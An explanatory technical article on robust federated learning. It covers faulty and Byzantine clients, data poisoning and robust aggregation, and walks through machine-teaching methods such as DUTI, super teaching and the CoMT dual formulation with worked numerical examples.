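# Robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Machine Teaching

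## Federated learning and the faults that damage it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold separately. Each party, or client, keeps its examples on its own phone, hospital computer or sensor, uses them to compute a change to the model, and sends only that change to a central server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phone keyboards and photo collections in mind.

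Because each client keeps its data private, nobody else can inspect it, and any errors in it pass into the shared model unnoticed. Collaborative machine teaching is one proposed remedy. In *Robust Federated Training via Collaborative Machine Teaching using Trusted Instances*, Han and Zhang (2019) had clients use a few verified examples to repair and select their own training data while the shared model was training. In *Robust Federated Learning via Collaborative Machine Teaching*, Han and Zhang (2020) revised the method and tested it on more datasets and against more competing methods.

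Federated learning is in everyday use on phones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" voice detection among the applications. It distinguishes training on phones, which can involve up to ten billion devices, from training shared by two to a hundred organisations. Hospitals are the standard example of the second setting, where practice lags well behind research. According to *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (2026), one tumour study, FeTS, trained across 71 sites on 6,314 cases. But a German network with its software in all 38 university hospitals has published federated training from only six of them, on 582 lung scans. Of 107 health-care studies, only ten reported real clinical deployment.

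### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the server picks the clients that will take part; a phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on wi-fi. The server then sends the current model, a long list of numbers $w_t$, to the chosen clients.

Each client now trains that model on its own examples. It takes a small batch $b$, computes the gradient of the error (the direction in which the error rises fastest) and moves the model a short step the other way:

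$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $\ell$ is the error and $\eta$ the step size. The client repeats this over its data, perhaps several times, and sends the resulting model $w^k_{t+1}$ back. The server averages what it receives from the $K$ clients, giving more weight to those with more data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} \, w^k_{t+1}$$

Client $k$ has $n_k$ examples, and all clients together have $n$. The average becomes the new shared model, and the next round begins. According to Avent and colleagues, a typical round on phones involves 50 to 5,000 devices, and a model needs 500 to 10,000 rounds, which take one to ten days.

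McMahan and colleagues named this procedure Federated Averaging. If every client takes one step using all its data, averaging the models gives exactly the same result as averaging the gradients and taking one step at the server. Papers therefore use the two interchangeably, and "update" can mean a model or a gradient. Starting all clients from the same model each round also matters. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition models trained from different random starting points gave a bad model, while averaging two trained from the same starting point gave a model better than either.

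Averaging the clients' updates means that one faulty client can outweigh all the others. Suppose five clients hold equal amounts of data, and their updates to one number in the model are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The mean is 1.0. If a fault makes the fifth client send −50 instead of 1.2, the mean becomes −9.24, and the model takes a large step in the negative direction even though the other four clients sent values close to +1.

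A client that knows the other updates can control the mean exactly. To force the mean to −3, it multiplies −3 by five, the number of clients, subtracts the 3.8 that the others sent in total, and sends −18.8. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that if the server combines updates by any weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights, one client can set the result to any vector. Weighting by the amount of data therefore does not help. This attack rests on the strong assumption that the client knows the other updates, but a client that doesn't know them can still ruin the average by sending a large enough number.

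Most of the difficulty in this field comes from faults that are less obvious than a −50 beside four values near 1.

### How faults differ

A loose wire in a factory's temperature sensor might produce one reading of 900 degrees among thousands of ordinary ones. A range check finds this isolated outlier, which may do little harm anyway among so many good examples. A miscalibrated sensor that always reads eight degrees high is worse, because each reading is plausible and agrees with its neighbours, so comparing the client's readings with one another does not reveal the error. Han and Zhang call such errors systematic and note that the corrupted examples "appear self-consistent". Their 2020 experiments imitate the miscalibrated sensor in an extreme form. They scaled every feature to lie between −1 and +1, then added noise whose average differed between clients and ranged from −5 to +5. An offset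 of 4 would fail even a crude range check if the client knew the true range, so these experiments are better evidence about severe corruption than about subtle corruption.

An error can be in an example's features, which are its measurements or pixels, or in its label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. A clinic that habitually records doubtful scans as healthy has sound images but biased labels. Avent and colleagues give cases where the labels are right but the features are wrong, such as low-resolution phone pictures that software has enlarged, or images whose pixels were inverted by a bug in data preparation. The remedy has to match the type of error, because relabelling cannot repair an inverted image. DUTI, the 2018 method for a single data holder from which Han and Zhang took the idea of verified examples, changes only labels.

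The pattern of wrong labels can matter as much as their number. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of label flipping. Symmetric flipping spreads the wrong labels evenly over all the other classes, while pair flipping changes each class into one particular similar class. If there are ten classes and 60 per cent of labels are wrong, under symmetric flipping the right label still appears 40 per cent of the time and each wrong one less than 7 per cent, so a model that learns the most common label for each sort of input learns the right one. Under pair flipping, a single wrong label appears 60 per cent of the time, so the model learns that one instead. This is why corrupting more than half the data ruins the model in some experiments but not in others.

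Corruption may also be concentrated in a few clients or spread across many. Suppose there are five hospitals of equal size. If one hospital's archive is worthless, the number of faulty clients, $f$, is 1 out of $K = 5$, and the server receives four clean updates and one bad one. If instead all five have the same defective scanner, which spoils a fifth of the images at each, the corrupted share of each client's own data, $q$, is 0.2. One fifth of all the data is bad in both cases, but in the second every update is slightly off, so the server has no clean update for comparison.

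Which is worse? Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, worked out the error that remains after training with the best possible method of a broad class. In the letters used here it grows in proportion to

$$\frac{f}{K} \cdot \frac{\zeta^2}{\mu} + q \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $\zeta^2$ measures how much the gradients of honest clients differ from one another, $\sigma^2$ how much gradients vary between examples within one client, and $\mu$ is a constant describing the shape of the error surface. If the hospitals see very different patients, $\zeta^2$ is large and the ruined archive does more damage than the five scanners, because the server cannot distinguish a ruined client from an honest one with unusual patients. The analysis requires fewer than half of the clients to be faulty. It offers no comfort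 in the situation that Han and Zhang set out to handle, where systematic errors affect more than 60 per cent of the training data in the 2020 paper and more than 90 per cent in the 2019 one.

Finally, faults differ in whether the client still processes its data correctly. Suppose an attacker has installed malware on a phone. If the malware swaps the labels on stored photos but leaves the training program alone, the phone correctly computes an update from corrupted data. Farhadkhani and colleagues class this as data poisoning. If the malware takes over the training program, the phone can send any update, such as the −18.8 in the earlier example, regardless of its photos. Such a client is Byzantine, the standard term in distributed computing for a machine that behaves arbitrarily. A Byzantine client can do everything a poisoned one can, because it can send any update that a poisoned dataset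 would produce.

Neither "poisoned" nor "Byzantine" need imply malice. A miscalibrated sensor has the same effect on training as deliberate poisoning, and Blanchard and colleagues count stalled processes among the causes of Byzantine failure. Avent and colleagues judge accidental faults generally less damaging than attacks but potentially more common. The distinction between poisoned and Byzantine clients is critical when choosing a defence, because any method that repairs data on the client relies on the client to carry out the repair, and a Byzantine client may not do it.

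### Honest clients that look faulty

Honest clients usually send dissimilar updates, which makes everything described so far harder. McMahan and colleagues noted from the outset that what one person types or photographs is not representative of what everyone does. This difference between honest clients' data is called heterogeneity, and the technical literature often calls such data "non-IID". Huang and colleagues separate two forms of it. The mix of labels can vary, as when hospitals specialise in different diseases, or the same label can go with different features, as when one client's cats have different coats from another's.

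A hospital that treats a rare cancer will send an update unlike those of four general hospitals, because it alone has data from which the model can learn about that cancer. The server receives only the updates, so this one may look just like an update from a hospital with a corrupted archive. Avent and colleagues warn that a long tail of unusual users "may be mistaken for noisy model updates".

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, illustrated the problem with a small example in which each client holds either −1 or +1, and one more client holds −1 than +1. With five clients, the mean is −0.2, which reflects the nearly even split. The median, which ignores how far away the extreme values lie, is −1, and the two clients holding +1 have no effect on it.

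They then showed the same effect in training, with 20 clients, none of them faulty, and a set of handwritten digits in which some digits were much rarer than others. When every client had a similar mix of digits, plain averaging reached 98.8 per cent accuracy, and a median taken separately for each number in the model reached 97.7 per cent. When the mix differed between clients, plain averaging stayed at 98.8 per cent but the median fell to 80.4 per cent. They reported that the rules that failed had learned only the two or three most common digits. One robust rule, which shortens long updates instead of discarding them, lost no accuracy, so the damage is avoidable. But a defence can do more harm than the fault it guards against, particularly when no client is faulty.

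Work from 2026 still treats this as an open problem. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) proves that outliers can bias the results of two established rules, including the update-shortening rule that did well in the digit test. It attributes the rules' failure under high heterogeneity and many outliers to this bias. In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026) cite the instability of outlier checks on uneven data as a reason to monitor the training errors that clients report instead of their updates, but they tested this on only five clients.

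### Verified examples and two scores

Updates alone may not reveal which client is wrong, so outside evidence about the data, such as trusted instances, would help. A trusted instance is a training example whose features and label have been verified by a domain expert or someone else competent. Because verification is expensive, Han and Zhang suggest having about one for every hundred training examples, which is generally too few to train a good model on their own. Trusted instances can still be used to test a model, because one that has learned from bad data will tend to get them wrong.

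To measure how well a defence works, Han and Zhang train a model on corrupted data and then score its predictions on clean examples that it has not seen. Where the model predicts a quantity, they use R-squared:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

The true values are $y_i$, the predictions $\hat{y}_i$ and the average true value $\bar{y}$. A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than always guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. A defended model's score is meaningful mainly in comparison with the score from training on clean data. On CPUSMALL, one of the test datasets, clean training gives only 0.71, so a defended model that reaches 0.71 performs as well as one trained on clean data.

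Where the model sorts examples into two classes, they use AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average.

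Systematic corruption can push a model's AUC below 0.5, which means that its ranking is reversed. On IJCNN, a dataset of about 50,000 examples, training on clean data gave an AUC of 0.92. Han and Zhang then selected 80 per cent of the training labels for flipping, and ordinary training on the corrupted data plus a few trusted instances gave an AUC of 0.12. The model had learned the pattern in the data backwards, so inverting its scores would have given 0.88. Training on trusted instances alone, equal in number to 1 per cent of the dataset, gave 0.65.

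Han and Zhang address these faults by having clients use trusted instances to correct and select their examples as the shared model trains. The main alternative, robust aggregation, leaves the data as it is and has the server combine updates by a rule, such as a median, that limits how far any unusual update can move the model.

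## Using a few verified examples to find errors in training data

A model's mistake on a trusted instance does not show which of its thousands of training examples, if any, caused the mistake. One way to find out is to work out how the training data would have to change for the model to be correct. Machine teaching studies this kind of question, which is the reverse of learning a model from data. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defines the task as finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model.

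### Teaching as the inverse of learning

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of supplying examples to a model that has to learn a cut-off between 0 and 1, above which the answer is yes. From $n$ random labelled examples, the model can place the cut-off to within about $1/n$, so an error of 0.001 takes about 1,000 examples. If the model can choose which points get labelled, it can halve the remaining interval each time and needs about ten. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs two examples, such as a "no" at 0.2995 and a "yes" at 0.3005 for a cut-off of 0.3.

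Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, gave this idea a measure, the teaching dimension. It is the number of examples that a teacher needs for the hardest target in a given class of possible rules $C$:

$$TD(C) = \max_{c \in C} \; \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}(c)} |T|$$

Here $\mathcal{T}(c)$ contains every set of labelled examples that fits the rule $c$ and no other rule in the class. Suppose a panel has 100 switches, and either all work or exactly one is broken. If one is broken, a single example (the broken switch) identifies the rule. If all work, the teacher has to show all 100, because any switch left out might be the broken one. The teaching dimension is therefore 100, and it would drop to 1 if "all work" were not a possibility.

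Goldman and Kearns assumed that the teacher doesn't know the learner's algorithm, only that the learner will choose a rule that fits every example. Later work usually assumes the teacher knows the algorithm, which can change what the teacher should show. Suppose a learner fits a line $y = \theta x$ by ridge regression, a method that pulls its estimate towards zero, here with strength 0.5. To teach $\theta = 2$, a correct example would be $x = 1$, $y = 2$, but the learner would then estimate only $2/1.5 = 1.33$. The teacher should instead show the false label $y = 3$, so that the learner gets $3/1.5 = 2$.

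In general form, the teacher chooses a dataset $D$ to solve

$$\min_{D} \; \text{Risk}(\hat\theta) + \eta \, \text{Cost}(D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta = A(D)$$

where $A$ is the learning algorithm, the risk measures how far the learned model $\hat\theta$ is from what the teacher wants, and $\eta$ sets how much the teacher minds the cost of the data. The problem has two levels, because the learner solves a minimisation problem of its own inside the teacher's.

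*Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) uses this formula to describe data poisoning, with the attacker as the teacher and the size of the tampering as the cost. One experiment uses the number of days that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the 101 points falls by about a day per decade, and the imagined attacker wants to hide this warming trend by altering the data as little as possible. The best attack spreads small changes over the century if the tampering is measured by the sum of the squared changes, but alters only a single year if it is measured by the sum of their absolute sizes.

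### How DUTI traces errors

A poisoner calculates the smallest change to good data that makes a model wrong. In *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018) use the same calculation to find errors. Their method, DUTI (Debugging Using Trusted Items), looks for the smallest change to doubtful labels that makes the model right about the trusted instances. It flags the labels that have to change as possible errors, and a human expert then checks them.

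DUTI takes the learning algorithm, $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$ whose labels may be wrong, and a much smaller number $m$ of trusted instances $(\tilde x_i, \tilde y_i)$. The expert can attach a confidence $c_i$ to each trusted instance and sets a budget, the number of suspect examples he or she is willing to check. The algorithm must minimise a smooth, bowl-shaped objective with one lowest point, so that each training set yields exactly one model. Ridge regression and regularised logistic regression meet this condition, but deep neural networks generally do not.

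Where the labels are numbers, let $\delta_i$ be the change to label $i$. DUTI then solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; E_{\text{trusted}}(\theta) + E_{\text{train}}(\theta, \delta) + \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|$$

subject to $\theta$ being the model that the algorithm learns from the altered labels:

$$\theta = \arg\min_{\beta} \; E_{\text{train}}(\beta, \delta) + \lambda \, \Omega(\beta)$$

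$E_{\text{trusted}}$ is the model's average error on the trusted instances, each weighted by its confidence $c_i$. $E_{\text{train}}$ is its average error on the training examples with their altered labels, and $\lambda\Omega$ is the learner's usual penalty on complicated models. Counting the error on trusted instances pushes the model to agree with them. Counting the training error keeps the altered labels consistent with one another, since a model cannot fit labels that contradict their neighbours. The last term penalizes every change to a label. Zhang and colleagues set every $c_i$ to 100 in their experiments, so the average error on trusted instances counted a hundred times as much as that on the training data.

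Solving this directly would be slow, because testing any set of changes means training a new model, and there are too many possible sets to test one by one. The bowl shape offers a way out. At the bottom of the bowl the slope is zero, and it is zero nowhere else, so the instruction "train a model" can give way to an equation, known as the optimality or KKT condition:

$$g(\delta, \theta) = \nabla_\theta \left[ E_{\text{train}}(\theta, \delta) + \lambda \, \Omega(\theta) \right] = 0$$

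This leaves one level of optimisation. The equation ties the model to the labels, and the implicit function theorem gives the rate at which the model moves when a label moves:

$$\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial \delta} = -\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial g}{\partial \delta}$$

In the simplest case, the model is a single number, the average of 100 labels. The condition is then $\theta = \frac{1}{100}\sum_i (y_i + \delta_i)$, so raising any one label by 1 raises $\theta$ by 0.01. In a more complex model, this rate differs between examples, and DUTI uses the rates to find which labels would do most to correct the prediction on a trusted instance. It changes the labels slightly in the most useful direction, updates the model and repeats.

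The weight $\gamma$ on the last term, which penalizes label changes, controls how many labels change. Without this penalty, DUTI could fit the trusted instances by shifting nearly every label slightly, and the expert would have no shortlist. A squared penalty would not help much, because changing ten labels by 0.1 each would add only a tenth of the penalty for changing one label by 1. With absolute values the two penalties are equal, so DUTI tends to change the few labels with the most effect, as in the attack that altered a single year of the lake's record. DUTI starts with the largest $\gamma$ at which any label changes, then halves it repeatedly, adding new suspects to the list until there are more than the budget allows. Labels that change earlier, when $\gamma$ is larger, rank as stronger suspects.

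Class labels need one more step, since no label lies halfway between "repaid" and "defaulted". DUTI can split each example's label among the classes, say 0.7 to one and 0.3 to another, and it penalizes the share moved away from the original label. If a different class ends up with the largest share, DUTI flags the example and proposes that class as the correction.

### What DUTI found

Zhang and colleagues knew of no public dataset with a record of its real errors, so they tested DUTI on four main problems in which they had made or defined the errors themselves.

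| Test | Training examples | Wrong labels | Trusted instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine curve | 100 | 24 | 3 |
| German loans | 340 | 96 | 40 |
| Adult income | 1,000 | 218 | 40 |
| Handwritten digits | 400 | 133 | 160 |

A test on a sine curve shows most clearly that DUTI can find systematic errors. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 noisy points from two periods of the curve and flipped the second peak from positive to negative, which changed 24 labels. The flipped points form a smooth trough, so none stands out from its neighbours. The three trusted instances lay near one side of the trough and did not cover it. The 25 points that DUTI flagged most strongly included errors throughout the trough, and its corrections closely followed the true curve, although the learner had no built-in information about sine functions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the term that keeps altered labels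 consistent, because once the trusted instances have pulled up one side of the trough, leaving the rest down would make a poor fit.

Two simpler methods missed half of the errors in the same test. One flagged the training points nearest to a trusted instance. The other used influence functions, which estimate how slightly changing each label on its own would affect the predictions on trusted instances. This second method is roughly equivalent to only the first step of DUTI's search, and it found errors only close to the trusted instances.

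For the loan test, Zhang and colleagues used German credit records in which earlier research had suggested a bias against applicants aged 25 or under. They trained a model on 620 older applicants and treated its decisions as correct. The training set held 340 other applicants, half of them young. For 96 of these 340, the recorded label disagreed with the model, and these labels counted as errors. DUTI outperformed the competing methods at finding them, and also at finding errors in the income data, where the suspected bias was against women. But some of the 96 may be sound decisions that the model got wrong. The test therefore shows that DUTI can recover a chosen standard from 40 examples of it, but doesn't show that DUTI can find unfair decisions.

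The digit test has more reliable ground truth. A neural network imitated an annotator with poor eyesight by labelling heavily blurred copies of 400 images, and it got 133 wrong. DUTI then worked with the sharp images and the network's labels. Among the first 200 labels it flagged, it proposed the right digit for more than half of the 133 errors. The influence method found wrong labels nearly as well but was worse at correcting them.

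In all four tests, between 22 and 33 per cent of the labels were wrong. Han and Zhang's federated experiments use far higher proportions. Trusted instances were also plentiful, except in the sine curve and income tests. The digit test had 40 for every hundred training examples and the loan test had 12, while Han and Zhang suggest one. The scores measure how well DUTI found and corrected wrong labels, so they are only indirect evidence of how accurate a model trained on the repaired data would be.

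### Three limits

A model can get a trusted instance wrong even when every training label is right. Zhang and colleagues illustrate three such cases. A straight-line model cannot follow a curved boundary. A trusted instance may lie in a region with almost no training data to guide the model's prediction. Or the labels may be inherently noisy near the boundary and the model flexible enough to fit the noise. In each case DUTI will still suggest labels to change, even though they are all correct. An expert who checks them can notice that they are correct and look for another cause, so the human check is an important part of the method.

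Trusted instances can also be correct but fail to reveal errors in the training data. The DUTI paper opens with an invented example in which a ministry hires graduates of a school for wizards. A fair rule would consider only their education, but past decisions discriminated against well-educated graduates from non-magical families. Two well-placed trusted instances reveal this bias. Two graduates from magical families, one with top marks who deserved the job and one with the lowest marks who did not, would not have revealed it, because both would have been consistent with the biased records. Zhang and colleagues offer no theory of how many trusted instances are enough or where they should lie, and in federated learning this question arises separately for each client.

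Finally, DUTI is slow. Each step amounts to retraining the model and can take minutes on large datasets. The 2018 version could handle a few thousand examples. DUTI also needs all the training data in one place, because its optimality condition sums over the whole training set.

### Choosing data instead of correcting it

A teacher who cannot change labels can still choose which examples the learner sees. In *Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset*, Ma, Nowak and colleagues (2018) showed that a learner can do better with a well-chosen subset than with the full training set, an effect they called super teaching.

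Their main example again uses a cut-off, this time at 0, and a learner that estimates it as the midpoint between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". Suppose the data contain a "no" at −0.30 and −0.04 and a "yes" at 0.10 and 0.31. From all four points, the learner's estimate is 0.03, the midpoint of −0.04 and 0.10. If the teacher shows only −0.30 and 0.31, the estimate is 0.005. With $n$ random points, the error shrinks like $1/n$ when the learner sees the full set and like $1/n^2$ when it sees only the most symmetric pair.

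The teacher improves the result because it knows that the answer is 0 and picks the pair at −0.30 and 0.31, whose midpoint is close to 0. The pair is no more informative in itself than the other two points. Ma and colleagues describe this as encoding the answer in a choice of examples, which the learner then decodes. Some learners cannot benefit, such as one that estimates the top of a range by the largest value it has seen. It never overestimates, so removing data can only leave its estimate unchanged or lower it.

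Barak-Pelleg and Berend (2026), in *Power and Limits of Subset Selection in Statistical Estimation*, have since proved that the effect is widespread. For a learner that averages its data, they assume only that observations near the true mean are not vanishingly rare. The best subset of $k$ observations out of $n$ then has an error of roughly $k!/n^k$, provided that $k$ grows more slowly than the cube root of $n$. For subsets of three from 1,000 observations, this is 0.000000006, whereas the error of an ordinary average is on the order of 0.03. Their teacher must also know the target or the distribution behind the data. Both papers assume uncorrupted samples from that distribution, so their results don't show whether similar gains are possible with corrupted data.

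Finding the best subset also takes a lot of computation. Ma and colleagues wrote the task as a two-level problem with a yes-or-no variable for each example, used the optimality condition to reduce it to one level, and passed it to a general-purpose solver. With 1,024 examples and two features, the solver took about 23 minutes for logistic regression. The benefit shrank as the number of features grew. With 32 examples, the chosen subset cut the error to 0.3 per cent of its original value with two features, but only to 82 per cent with 32.

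### Several teachers at once

Han, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Collaborative and Privacy-Preserving Machine Teaching via Consensus Optimization*, spread super teaching over several clients. Each client selects part of its own data, and the learner trains on everything selected. To avoid yes-or-no choices, they give each example $j$ an adjustable weight $\alpha_j$ and write the model as a weighted sum of the examples, $Z\alpha$. They then minimise

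$$L(\alpha) + \lambda_\theta \, \|\theta^* - Z\alpha\|^2 + \lambda_\alpha \sum_j w_j |\alpha_j|$$

where $L$ is the learner's own training problem rewritten in terms of the weights, $\theta^*$ is the target model and $w_j$ adjusts the charge for each example. The middle term draws the model towards the target. The last term, like DUTI's charge for changes, pushes most weights towards zero. The examples with the largest remaining weights form the training set.

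The sum $Z\alpha$ splits into one part per client. In each round, every client adjusts the weights of its own examples while holding the other clients' parts fixed, then sends the server their weighted sum, a single vector. The server combines these vectors and sends the result back, so each client can account for the others' weights without seeing their data.

Is this coordination necessary, or could each client simply choose alone? Theorem 1 of the paper addresses the second option. Let $R$ be half the squared distance between a learned model and the target, $S_i$ the subset that client $i$ selects alone, and $S$ all these subsets together. Let $\tau$ limit how fast the gradient of the error on one example can change, and let each client use a penalty of strength $\lambda/K$ where the final learner uses $\lambda$. The theorem as printed is

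$$R(\hat\theta_S) \le \left(\frac{\tau}{\lambda K} + \frac{1}{K^2}\right) \sum_{i=1}^{K} R(\hat\theta_{S_i})$$

If no client's own risk exceeds $c$, the right-hand side is at most $(\tau/\lambda + 1/K)\,c$. Han and colleagues conclude that pooling independent choices is never guaranteed to beat individual teaching, and that clients should therefore share information.

An upper bound on the risk of independent teaching cannot show that coordination is needed, because independent teaching might do better than the bound. For example, a learner might average its data, with two clients selecting equally many examples. If one client's examples give an estimate 0.1 too high and the other's give one 0.1 too low, the pooled data give the exact answer without coordination. To show that coordination is needed, the theorem would have to provide a lower bound on this risk or a case in which pooling fails.

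The printed constant is also wrong. The proof averages the $K$ clients' objectives and treats the average as $\lambda$-strongly convex, meaning that its bowl curves upwards at a rate of at least $\lambda$. But averaging divides the penalty by $K$ as well, which guarantees a curvature of only $\lambda/K$. The proof also counts the error on one example per client where the objective adds up the errors on all $|S_i|$ selected examples. With both steps corrected, the same argument gives

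$$R(\hat\theta_S) \le \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left(\frac{\tau |S_i|}{\lambda} + \frac{1}{K}\right) R(\hat\theta_{S_i})$$

A small case confirms that the printed version fails. Let ten clients each hold one copy of the same example, $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, with error $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$, so that $\tau = 1$. Let $\lambda = 2$ and the target be 1. Each client alone obtains a model of 0.833, as does the learner with all ten copies, so the pooled risk equals each client's own. Under the printed theorem, it would be at most 0.6 times as large. When every client's risk is $c$, the corrected bound is at least $c$, so it neither guarantees nor rules out an improvement from pooling.

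In a classification experiment with 5,000 artificial data points divided among five clients, the teaching risk was 0.43 when the clients worked together and 0.54 when they chose independently. A single teacher with all the data reached 0.30, so coordination recovered less than half of the loss from splitting the data. The independent clients used Ma and colleagues' solver, while the coordinated ones used the new weighting method, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.54 may come from the method rather than the cooperation. Most of the paper's other comparisons also favour the coordinated clients, but with 50,000 points and ten clients the independent ones did better, at 0.22 against 0.36. The gain in speed is much larger, at about 7 seconds against 201 in the five-client test, though the times were measured on different computing systems.

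A bigger obstacle to using this method against corrupted data is that every client must know the target model $\theta^*$ in advance. Han and colleagues made their target by training a model on all the clients' data and then adding random noise as large as the model itself. A low teaching risk therefore means that the learned model is close to a deliberately distorted one, which may not predict well. In practice, nobody in a federation has the right model beforehand, and a server that had it could just send it to the clients.

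Zhu and colleagues point out that a teacher doesn't need a target model if it measures success by the error on a set of evaluation examples. Trusted instances serve as these examples in both DUTI and CoMT, the collaborative machine teaching method of Han and Zhang.

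## How clients repair their data and train a model together

DUTI needs all the training data in one place and an expert to check the labels it flags. A federation cannot pool its data and can rarely get much expert checking. CoMT replaces both with one joint calculation in which the clients repair their data and train the model at the same time.

### The case for repair during training

Han and Zhang designed CoMT for federations in which most clients hold corrupted data, so the server has no reliable majority of updates to compare against. They argue that methods that treat faulty updates as outliers must make assumptions about the noise, and that nobody in a federation sees enough of the data to justify them. CoMT needs no such assumptions because it counts a change to the data as an improvement if the change brings the model closer to the trusted instances, whatever caused the error.

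"Robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Machine Teaching" also claims practical advantages for its method. Training examples never leave the client, because clients exchange only vectors with one entry per model parameter, which means 22 numbers for the IJCNN dataset. The method produces a usable model, whereas DUTI produces a list of suspect labels and earlier teaching methods needed to know the right model in advance. Clients can change features as well as labels, and can leave examples out. Not every client needs trusted instances, because all clients fit the same model.

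### Two levels of choice

For each example $i$ of client $k$, the clients choose altered features $X'$, an altered label $Y'$ and a yes-or-no variable $b$ that decides whether the model trains on the example. The 2020 paper states the task as

$$\min_{X',\,Y',\,b} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i=1}^{n_k} b_i^k \left[ d(X_i'^k, X_i^k) + d(Y_i'^k, Y_i^k) \right] + \lambda_b \sum_{k,i} b_i^k$$

Here $d$ measures the size of a change and $\lambda_b$ is the penalty for each example used. The model must be the one the learning algorithm produces from the selected, altered examples. It must also predict every trusted instance correctly and agree with the altered labels. Without the trusted instances, selecting nothing and changing nothing would minimize the objective.

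As in DUTI, one minimisation is nested inside another, but the yes-or-no variables make this version much harder. A hundred examples allow about $10^{30}$ subsets, and solvers for such problems usually need one computer with access to all the data. Han and Zhang therefore rewrite the task in its dual form, which removes the inner minimisation and replaces each yes-or-no variable with an adjustable weight.

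### One weight for every example

Ridge regression normally chooses one number per feature. It looks for the model $w$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \frac{\lambda_w}{2} \|w\|^2$$

The dual form of the same problem chooses one number per training example, $\alpha_i$, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{2\lambda_w} \Big\| \sum_i \alpha_i x_i \Big\|^2 + \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \alpha_i^2 - \sum_i \alpha_i y_i$$

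The model is then a weighted sum of the examples:

$$w = \frac{1}{\lambda_w} \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$$

Take two examples that both have $x = 1$, with labels 2 and 4, and let $\lambda_w = 1$. Solving the first problem gives $w = 6/3 = 2$. Solving the second gives the examples weights of 0 and 2, which add up to the same $w$. The first example has a weight of zero because the model predicts its label exactly, and deleting it would leave the model unchanged.

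The dual also gives a bound on how far a candidate model is from the best one. For any choice of weights, the negated dual expression is a lower bound on the best model's objective value. Weights of 1 and 1 give a bound of 3 and produce a model with an objective value of 4, so no model can improve on it by more than 1. This difference is called the duality gap. At the best weights the gap is zero, and in this example both values are 4.

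*Communication-Efficient Distributed Dual Coordinate Ascent* (Jaggi, Smith and colleagues, 2014) used this form to train one model on several machines. CoMT bases its division of labour on the paper's method, CoCoA. Each machine adjusts the weights of its own examples. The other machines' weights affect it only through their combined contribution to $w$, so that vector is all it needs from them. In the paper's tests, CoCoA reached a given accuracy 25 times as quickly, on average, as the best competing methods of its kind.

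Machines that work in parallel can overcorrect, because each computes a change to remove the whole error. Suppose five clients each hold one example with $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, and $\lambda_w = 1$. The right answer is $5/6$, or about 0.83. If the server adds the clients' changes in full, the model goes to 2.5, then −2.5, then 7.5, and never converges. If each client applies only a fifth of its change, the model goes to 0.5, 0.70 and 0.78, approaching the right answer. CoMT uses the same scaling by default.

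### The combined formula

CoMT adds the trusted instances and the repairs to the dual. For ridge regression with changes to features only, the clients minimise

$$\frac{1}{2\lambda_w} \Big\| \sum_i \alpha_i (x_i + \beta_i) \Big\|^2 + \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \alpha_i^2 - \sum_i \alpha_i y_i + \lambda_t \sum_j (w \cdot \tilde x_j - \tilde y_j)^2 + \lambda_\alpha \sum_i |\alpha_i| + \lambda_Z \sum_i \|\beta_i\|^2$$

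over all the weights $\alpha_i$ and all the changes $\beta_i$. The sums over $i$ cover the examples of every client, and $w$ is the weighted sum of the altered examples.

The first three terms are the dual of ridge regression, with $x_i + \beta_i$ in place of $x_i$. The first of them includes the usual penalty on large models. The term with $\lambda_t$ is the model's squared error on the trusted instances, and a larger $\lambda_t$ makes the model fit them more closely. The penalty with $\lambda_\alpha$ pushes weights towards zero, in place of the yes-or-no variables. The penalty with $\lambda_Z$ keeps the changes to the data small. The 2020 paper's formula also replaces $y_i$ with an altered label and penalises the squared change in the same way.

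For logistic regression, the dual has different first terms and every weight lies between 0 and 1. In this case, the clients adjust each example's classification margin, which combines its features with its label, so they don't have to search separately for labels to flip.

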